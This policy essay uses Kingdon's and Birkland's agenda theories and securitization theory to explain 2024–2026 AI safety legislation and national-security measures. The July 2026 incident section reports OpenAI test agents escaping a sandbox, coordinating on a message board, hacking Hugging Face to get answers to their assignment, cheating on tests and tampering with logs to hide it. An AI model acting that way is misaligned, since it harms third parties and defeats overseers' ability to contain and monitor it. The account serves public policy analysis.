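Campaigners had proposals for audits, compute thresholds and bans ready well before most legislators wanted them. California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, legislators in Washington and London proposed banning superintelligence. Neither ban had become law by early December 2026, but governments that opposed the bans had adopted milder measures. Two theories from political science help explain this timing.

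### Policy streams and focusing events

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy. He wanted to know why government suddenly takes up an idea that has been around for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he answered that three "streams" run through government, largely independent of one another.

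In the problem stream, statistics, complaints or a sudden event lead officials to see a condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and before anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure groups and changes in who holds office. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. In Kingdon's account, people he called policy entrepreneurs then present a proposal they already had as the answer to whatever has just happened, so legislators often respond to a new problem with a proposal that predates it.

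In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill off Alaska in March 1989 is a good example. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the accident. Birkland found that disasters don't always have this effect. Hurricanes led to less new policy than earthquakes, partly because an organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals to promote after earthquakes.

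Kingdon's theory is easy to apply too broadly, because once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable public mood and say that they came together. The theory is more useful for asking how long a proposal had existed before the problem appeared, and who blocked it if it failed.

### California's bill and the laws that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and protect employees who raised concerns. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked the developers every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

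The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored the bill with two other campaign groups. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Hollywood actors' union supported it. Most of the large AI companies, venture capitalists, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. The state assembly still passed it by 48 votes to 16.

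Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous month.

No AI disaster had happened when both houses of the legislature in California, the most populous American state, passed SB 1047. Legislators were acting on forecasts, and fear of future harm was enough to pass a detailed bill. The governor, who had the technology industry in his state and less contentious bills he could sign instead, vetoed it.

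Newsom then asked a group of academics, including Li, to advise on a replacement. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it that September. It kept the required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections from the earlier bill, but dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophic harm. Fines under SB 53 can't exceed $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends $100 million training one model.

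New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a clause that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

### From "safety" to "action"

The international mood had meanwhile turned against regulation. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In February 2025, France held the AI Action Summit in Paris, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.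 Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Evidence about the danger hadn't weakened before the Paris summit. Two weeks earlier, about 100 experts led by Bengio had published an international report on AI safety that described loss of control as a possible risk on which specialists disagreed. The main changes were political. Donald Trump had returned to office in January and revoked President Biden's order on AI, and governments were increasingly worried about falling behind their rivals. They lost interest in restraining models while the models were improving quickly, which counts against the view that policy simply follows capabilities.

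In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. According to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over material such as code and training data.

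### The July 2026 incident

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it didn't yet know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been running a security test in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The agent escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protection and monitoring.

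The first reports described a single agent, but in late August a technical report from OpenAI and an independent one from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the scale clearer. Liu (2026) summarised the later Senate testimony of METR's president, Chris Painter, in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they attacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

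The incident fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, one company was the victim, and it suggested that worse might follow. But nobody died, and the public learned the most alarming details five weeks late. Legislators took longer still, perhaps because Congress and Parliament do little in August.

The official responses came in September, as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was making news. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding internal communications and technical records by 1 October. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley accused OpenAI of omitting important details from its report and giving the outside investigators too little access. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published its findings in detail.

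Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, alleging that the company had broken California's law on access to computers. The group asked for a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI said the suit was "completely without merit".

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day, and Altman declined to attend. Hawley proposed holding AI developers to the same rule as other people: "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws on negligence and defective products might already apply, but that criminal statutes usually require proof of intent, which is difficult when an agent acted without instructions. He asked Congress to consider strict liability, under which a victim needn't prove fault, for cases of injury,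 death or damage to critical infrastructure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and wanted independent evaluation throughout a model's development.

### Fear and evidence after July

Much of what legislators proposed after July had been proposed before. Hawley's testing bill was ten months old when OpenAI made its announcement. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, four months before the incident, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have stopped the construction of data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Its opening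 lines cited experts' warnings of catastrophe.

Proposals also move from bill to bill. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a programme with the same name and in the same department as the one in Hawley's bill, within a package that also includes measures to protect children online. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) observes that lawmakers reuse legal definitions in much the same way. Kingdon's theory predicts this kind of reuse.

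An old remedy can still suit a new problem, so comparing each remedy with what the investigators found is more informative than considering its age. The agents escaped from a badly sealed test environment, coordinated without anyone noticing, and tampered with the records. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Rules on containment, monitoring, prompt reporting and access for outside investigators address these failures directly. Liability does too, because a company that has to pay for a break-in has more reason to seal its test environments.

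A ban on superintelligence addresses a danger that the incident only suggests. Supporters can reasonably argue that developers who can't keep today's agents inside a test are unlikely to contain much more capable ones. But the incident could also have resulted from careless engineering that a competent regulator could correct. It is stronger evidence that developers need supervision than that supervision would fail.

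The sponsors of the American ban presented the evidence in a way meant to frighten people. Their press release gives accurate figures for the incident, but the few messages it quotes from the agents' 70,000, including "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational," are probably among the most sinister. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, an undated summary from the Office of Rep. Sherman, warns that AI may become a "creature" with its own objectives and complains that there is virtually no research on preventing it from becoming self-aware. The July agents were dangerous whether or not they were self-aware, so such research might not have prevented the break-in.

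Hawley's letter combined both kinds of argument. He requested records of a real event, quoted Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's warnings about extinction, and then asked who would be liable if agents broke into banks or utilities. Fear probably helped the inquiry get attention. At the hearing he favoured payment for damage, a remedy that has little to do with extinction because no one would survive to claim it.

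A witness from the industrial security company Dragos gave the hearing a more modest example. An attacker had used AI to quickly try thousands of password combinations against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a useful precaution of the inexpensive, dull kind that no one campaigns for.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

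Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence. Their early summary had included systems that only match human performance. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the introduced text covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, so press reports that mentioned only such systems were right about the final version. The separate test about disempowering humanity remained.

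The bill also contains a pause that would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and common outside estimates put GPT-4 above it in 2023. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. This gives opponents of AI unusual power, because the pause might continue indefinitely if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders or Congress refused to fund it. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development began.

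People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving the company.

The sharpest criticism of the bill is that it would outlaw AI that people already use. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made this argument in November, citing a separate clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them.

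Published accounts of the bill describe at least five of the traits, and most are easy to find in existing systems. One is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, which OpenAI's agents did in July. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. The July agents disguised how they had completed their tasks, and Hobbhahn told senators that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people.

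The best evidence for the objection comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when they introduced it that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the clause covers those models.

A court might read the clause more narrowly and count a trait only when it is strong enough to lead to superintelligence. The sponsors also say in their summary that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expect some existing models to survive in modified form. That may be impractical, because a model that is good at writing and testing software is likely to be good at finding weaknesses in it, and a developer can't easily remove one skill and keep the other.

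So the objection is wrong about the definition of superintelligence in the introduced text but right about the precursor clause. The bill would in effect ban some of the most capable present-day AI as well as future superintelligence. Some of its supporters want that because they think the last safe moment to stop is before AI can improve itself. But such a ban is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and with his hopes for medical breakthroughs, unless those breakthroughs come from less capable models.

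Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but some safety advocates didn't. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary". On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct a federal standards institute to write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

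Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Casar seems to have accepted this. In an interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself without human control, and thought some Republicans might support it. That would repeat what happened in California, where a narrower bill replaced a broad one that had failed.

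### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that members often propose them to raise awareness. In an article presenting superintelligence as a matter of national security, Sobel described recent events as "an early warning shot" and counted more than 125 parliamentarians in a coalition that supports ControlAI's call for binding regulation.

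Three days after he introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a global treaty. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

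The life sentences in ControlAI's draft have overshadowed a requirement that deserves more attention. Before imposing precautions on developers, ministers would have to publish the dangers each precaution addressed, how it would reduce them, and the evidence that it went no further than necessary. They would have to review this assessment at least every six months. The drafters were willing to let evidence decide these details, but they treated the need for a ban as settled and didn't ask for a similar assessment of it.

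Parliament was due to consider the bill again on 13 November but probably didn't debate it then. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. In that debate Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, asked for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

### What governments adopted instead

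British ministers changed their position between July and November, but never moved towards a ban. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement, a minister answered a Lords question about AI legislation by promising a bill to make regulation support growth. By 12 October the government was preparing for agents that might "act beyond their instructions". In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister announced better cyber defences, a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and possible changes to a cyber security bill. Narayan also said the government couldn't rely only on AI companies to assess the risks.

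These measures address the July incident more directly than a ban does, but they leave a gap. Lord Wood of Anfield told the Lords on 28 September that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's agents caused the damage during a company's internal test, before anyone outside had used them. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed controls on internal deployment and training, compulsory incident reports and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British safeguards (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

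Burnham went further on 30 November. He told MPs that the AI Security Institute had written to warn him that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although this was highly uncertain. He proposed four principles: people must be able to control AI at every level; developers must be open about risks and incidents; independent experts should check the developers, perhaps from inside the laboratories; and AI should do good. He also said he didn't want to alarm anybody. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

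Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This statistic is what Kingdon calls an indicator, undramatic evidence that can keep a problem on the agenda after news coverage fades. It may exaggerate the trend, since people report more attacks of a kind they have recently learned to look for. Burnham's principles have no legal force, and he offered them as the start of a conversation.

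In the United States, President Trump partly reversed most of his earlier statements on AI. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The following week he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States was winning the race to develop it. On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies made voluntary commitments. The Washington Examiner reported on 4 October that he had announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

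By early November, Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Yet on 19 November, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had accepted that somebody should manage AI's risks, but not that the law should force companies to do it. The audit deadlines his task force announced in December fit this position, because no statute obliges the six companies to meet them.

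Either public alarm or requests from AI companies could explain the change. Trump began to move within weeks of Coxon's resignation, with midterm elections approaching. The heads of several AI companies were also asking for government action that autumn, and Trump, who often appeared with them, may have listened to them more than to voters. The timing fits both explanations, but the companies were willing to sign the accord, which is perhaps slightly better evidence for their influence.

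On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron had moved some way back towards emphasising safety since his summit 21 months earlier, but the call is not binding.

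### Proposals and outcomes

| Proposal | Main demands | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, shutdown ability, yearly audits, liability for catastrophes | Newsom vetoed it; SB 53 requires published plans and incident reports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Permanent ban, pause, new federal department | Not passed; companies agreed to hire auditors under a voluntary accord |
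| Sobel's bill (2026) | Criminal ban, controls on precursors, duty to seek a treaty | Ministers opposed it; they announced cyber defences and an incident team, and Burnham proposed four principles |
| International moratorium or treaty | Governments halt development together | Some governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which sets no limits |

In every row, the demand to stop or restrict development disappeared, but a duty or promise to disclose something remained. Fear seems to have influenced what legislators discussed much more than what governments adopted. If frightened politicians had simply done what frightened people asked, at least one government should have adopted a pause.

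The failure of the bans is weak evidence by itself, because only a few per cent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, and British backbenchers' bills do not fare much better. California's case is stronger evidence, because the legislature passed a strict bill and one official stopped it. In Britain too, the decisive opposition came from ministers, who control most of the parliamentary timetable and have to answer for economic growth as well as safety. People in such positions hear from companies, security agencies and foreign governments as well as campaigners, and disclosure offends fewer of these groups than any other remedy.

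Disclosure might also be the right policy. Newsom and the Californian report both argued that governments should learn more before they restrict more. The July incident lent some support to that view, as the public learned what had happened largely because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. But nobody has shown that published plans and hired auditors would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test. SB 53 was already in force in July and did not prevent the break-in.

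California tightened its approach slightly in September 2026, when Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. He had vetoed that sort of outside check two years earlier. Congress may also act later than its critics expect. It took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the same interval after OpenAI's announcement would end in December 2027.

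## National security and the fear of falling behind

No government banned superintelligence in 2026, but the United States abruptly restricted AI for other reasons. In June, it barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models within days of their release. In December, newspapers reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked AI companies to pause part of their research. The stated or reported concern in both cases was national security. Political scientists have a theory about how governments come to set aside ordinary rules in the name of national security.

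### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how people come to treat something as a security threat, whether or not it really is one. They called this process securitization. The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 illustrates its five parts: a speaker with authority, something with a claim to survive, a threat to its existence, an audience that accepts the threat, and exceptional measures. President Bush said that terrorism threatened the existence of the American nation and its freedoms. Congress and most of the public accepted this, which made exceptional measures legitimate, and Congress passed the Patriot Act, a sweeping surveillance law, in about six weeks. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill far more people every year than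 terrorists do, but governments deal with them through ordinary politics.

Buzan and colleagues called the speech a "securitizing move" and counted it as a success only if the audience accepted it. That meant people had to come to see an emergency measure as legitimate, even if no one adopted one.

The audience is the weakest part of securitization theory. Stritzel (2007) found tensions in how it connects the speech, the speaker and the audience, and *The Audience in Securitization Theory* examines how scholars can identify the people a speaker has to persuade. Without a way to do this, a historian who knows the outcome can always choose an audience that fits it.

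### Extinction and the race, step by step

The table applies the five steps to the extinction statement of May 2023 and to *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner from June 2024 that did much to popularise the idea of a race with China to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner had recently left OpenAI and was starting an AI investment firm.

| Step | Extinction statement | *Situational Awareness* |
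|---|---|---|
| Speaker | AI researchers and heads of AI companies | A former OpenAI researcher |
| What needs protection | Humanity | The United States and the "free world" |
| Mortal threat | AI | China building superintelligence first, or stealing it |
| Audience | Not named; in practice, governments and the public | American officials and the AI industry |
| Exceptional measure | None named | A government-led project to build superintelligence in secure laboratories |

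Many governments, the audience for the statement, agreed that the danger was serious. Roussel and colleagues list what followed within a year: President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit, and new safety institutes in Britain and the United States. But these were mostly ordinary acts of government. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) compare the order's reporting duties to the rules that drug companies and airlines already follow. They may understate how unusual the order was, since Biden based those duties on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Even so, no government halted anything. Governments accepted the warning but not that it justified breaking the normal rules, and the signatories hadn't asked them to break any particular rule.

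Humanity may also be hard to rally people around. Buzan and Wæver argued in 2009 that states and civilisations hold people's loyalty better because they have a clear outsider to define themselves against. In a 2023 dissertation that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, Nathan Sears studied past attempts to get governments to treat dangers to all humanity as matters of security. He concluded that these attempts failed mainly because rival great powers put national power first. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* adds that policymakers tend to "eternalize" nuclear weapons and climate change, coming to see them as things humanity can live with indefinitely.

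Aschenbrenner's claim avoided these problems because it involved a familiar enemy and something officials could build. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop artificial general intelligence. The recommendation closely resembles Aschenbrenner's idea, though nobody has shown that the commission took it from him.

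Critics in the AI safety field objected that the essay could help bring about the race it described. The essay dismissed a pause in a few words and then used the race as a reason not to pause. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. But if Chinese leaders believed that too, they would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. In a 2025 paper cited by Roussel and colleagues, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman concluded that restraint by both sides is the only sound strategy, because a race makes war and loss of control more likely.

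Aschenbrenner also considered the danger of losing control. He thought the problem was solvable, and wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two so that it would have time to spend some months on safety. His advice to protect models from theft also makes sense for people who fear AI more than they fear China, because security against Chinese spies makes models harder for terrorists to steal too.

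### China in Congress, 2026

Two years later, the fear of China was familiar in Congress. At a June hearing, lawmakers from both parties supported keeping the American lead (Quaggin (2026), *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Later that month, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks expressed alarm about China eroding it (Quaggin (2026), *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). In July, witnesses told lawmakers that the United States had to slow China down and speed itself up or fall well behind (Magnier (2026), *US must act quickly to counter China’s growing tech progress, lawmakers told*).

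People who shared this fear drew different conclusions from it. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reported that senators from both parties thought America might lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards around AI. Representative Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, wanted the country to do "whatever it takes" to win, but wrote that winning depended on smart policy rather than government control (Babin (2026), *Trump sees the China threat*). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Babin's committee that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI for scientific research. Republicans presented the programme as essential for staying ahead of China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), but the committee split along party lines over funding and priorities.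 Lawmakers would normally set such disputes aside in the face of a threat to national survival, so Congress seems to have been more willing to accept that the threat exists than to make sacrifices to meet it.

Some witnesses at a June hearing on espionage, however, cautioned against broad measures aimed at China, as Magnier (2026) noted in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. They had reason to worry, since the Justice Department had run a "China Initiative" against economic spying from 2018 to 2022, and several of its cases against university scientists collapsed.

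All these arguments assume that China is close behind and trying to win. That might be right, but countries can also race because they misjudge a rival. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead.

### Which fear has won exceptional measures

The best-known American measure restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The Biden administration introduced it in October 2022, citing China's military ambitions. ChatGPT was released nearly eight weeks later, so the public alarm that followed its release can't have caused the restrictions. President Trump later weakened them, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful chips if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. That condition is hard to reconcile with the belief that China's progress in AI threatens America's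 survival.

In June 2026, the government applied the same kind of control to finished models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and the company complied by taking both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The government feared what foreigners might do with a dangerous tool, which is different from fearing that the tool would act by itself.

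The NSA's reported request came closer to a moratorium. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two mathematical attacks, one on a new digital signature scheme and the other on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, and the company published both. Later findings were more worrying. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they might plausibly break important encryption with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) wrote that the agency wanted any further research limited to a small team that coordinated with it.

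Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed claims that it had asked for a pause. In a joint statement three days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses and restricted access to the findings, but they announced no pause. VandeHei also couldn't tell whether every company had complied.

If the reports are accurate, American officials asked for a halt to one line of AI research without a bill, a vote or a public hearing. The theory of securitization does not fit this case well, because the only audience was a few officials and executives, and the public never had a chance to accept or reject the measure.

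On this evidence, fear of foreign enemies has led to exceptional measures that fear of AI escaping human control has not. But the strength of the fear may be only part of the reason. Export law already allowed the Commerce Department to act in days, and the NSA has experts, the ability to work in secret and working relationships with the companies. No American agency has a comparable power to stop a company from building a system because it might endanger humanity. Officials could therefore act at once against a foreign user but would need a new law from Congress to act against superintelligence.

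### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments can take AI seriously without treating it as an enemy. They build on earlier scholars who distinguished the logic of threats, the logic of risks and ordinary politics. An airport deals with all three. Hijackers are a threat, so the airport uses armed guards and secret plans against them. Metal fatigue in aircraft is a risk that involves no enemy and can't be eliminated, so engineers inspect the planes and build in safety margins. Night flights are a matter for ordinary politics, so a council weighs residents' sleep against jobs.

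Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages in 25 documents by government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets to see which logic American institutions applied to AI. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 10.67 per cent of the labels concerned militarization and 3.34 per cent regulation. The report also mentioned China 696 times. In Biden's 2023 executive order, 1.60 per cent of the labels concerned militarization and 20.32 per cent regulation. The researchers suggest that an institution's job shapes how it talks about AI, although they also considered the party in power as an explanation. The difference between these two documents is not surprising, since a national security commission is expected to write about military matters. Comparing the same agency under different presidents would be more informative.

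They prefer to treat AI as a risk rather than a threat, because treating it as a threat encourages secrecy and lets governments bypass normal decision-making, while rivals can work together on a shared risk. In the long run, they want ordinary politics to handle AI. They concede that constant talk of risk can leave people feeling permanently insecure, and that their approach needs trust between countries that have little of it. They also accept that governments would probably have to securitize AI first if they wanted to register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability.

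Aviation engineers learned how large to make their safety margins partly by studying crashes. Ordinary risk management therefore seems well suited to incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, but less suited to a failure that nobody would survive.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Opponents of a moratorium often say that no state would keep to one, because whoever raced ahead while the others paused would win. Roussel and colleagues examined this argument using game theory. Their full model has two states, each of which chooses once between racing and pausing, whereas the calculation based on their risk estimate had only one player.

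If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser receives nothing when *W* is 1. If the winner loses control, both states receive −*C*. The chance of losing control is 15 per cent for a winner that raced and zero for one that paused.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and *W* is 1. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Pausing slows a state down, so a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time, at the level of technological uncertainty in the researchers' main example. The table shows one state's average payoff for three values of *C*.

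| *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). Both states therefore race and get 0.28, although both would have got 0.50 if they had paused. When *C* is 5, a state does better to match its rival's choice, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. When *C* is 10, a state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does.

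The general condition for a state to keep to a pause while its rival also pauses is

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/*σ*</sup>) × *q* − 1

Here *q* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *σ* is the technological uncertainty, which is 0.1 in this example. The higher *σ* is, the less a burst of speed affects who wins. For equal rivals, the condition requires *C* to be at least about 1.6. Pausing against a rival that races becomes worthwhile only when *C* reaches about 8.9. If *W* falls to 0.7, because the loser would still share some of the benefits, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

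The model therefore represents the fear of China and the fear of superintelligence as different numbers. A senator who says that defeat by China would be a catastrophe is arguing for a high *W*, which makes racing more attractive. A campaigner who warns of extinction is arguing for a high *C*. The outcome depends on what governments believe, and Chinese leaders' beliefs matter as much as American leaders'. When President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", he was in effect choosing a low *C*. The researchers argue that the perceived cost has risen since 2023, citing expert statements, polls and government actions. But much of that evidence is about the public and scientists, and Trump has since revoked the executive order they mention.

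The formula also gives a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's hope that a lead would allow time for safety. Suppose one state has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. It would keep to a shared pause if *C* were at least about 0.4, but its rival would do so only if *C* were at least about 2.8. If *C* were 2, equal rivals could maintain a pause, but if one state had this lead, the weaker state would race and the leader would then race too. Trying to get ahead before negotiating could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

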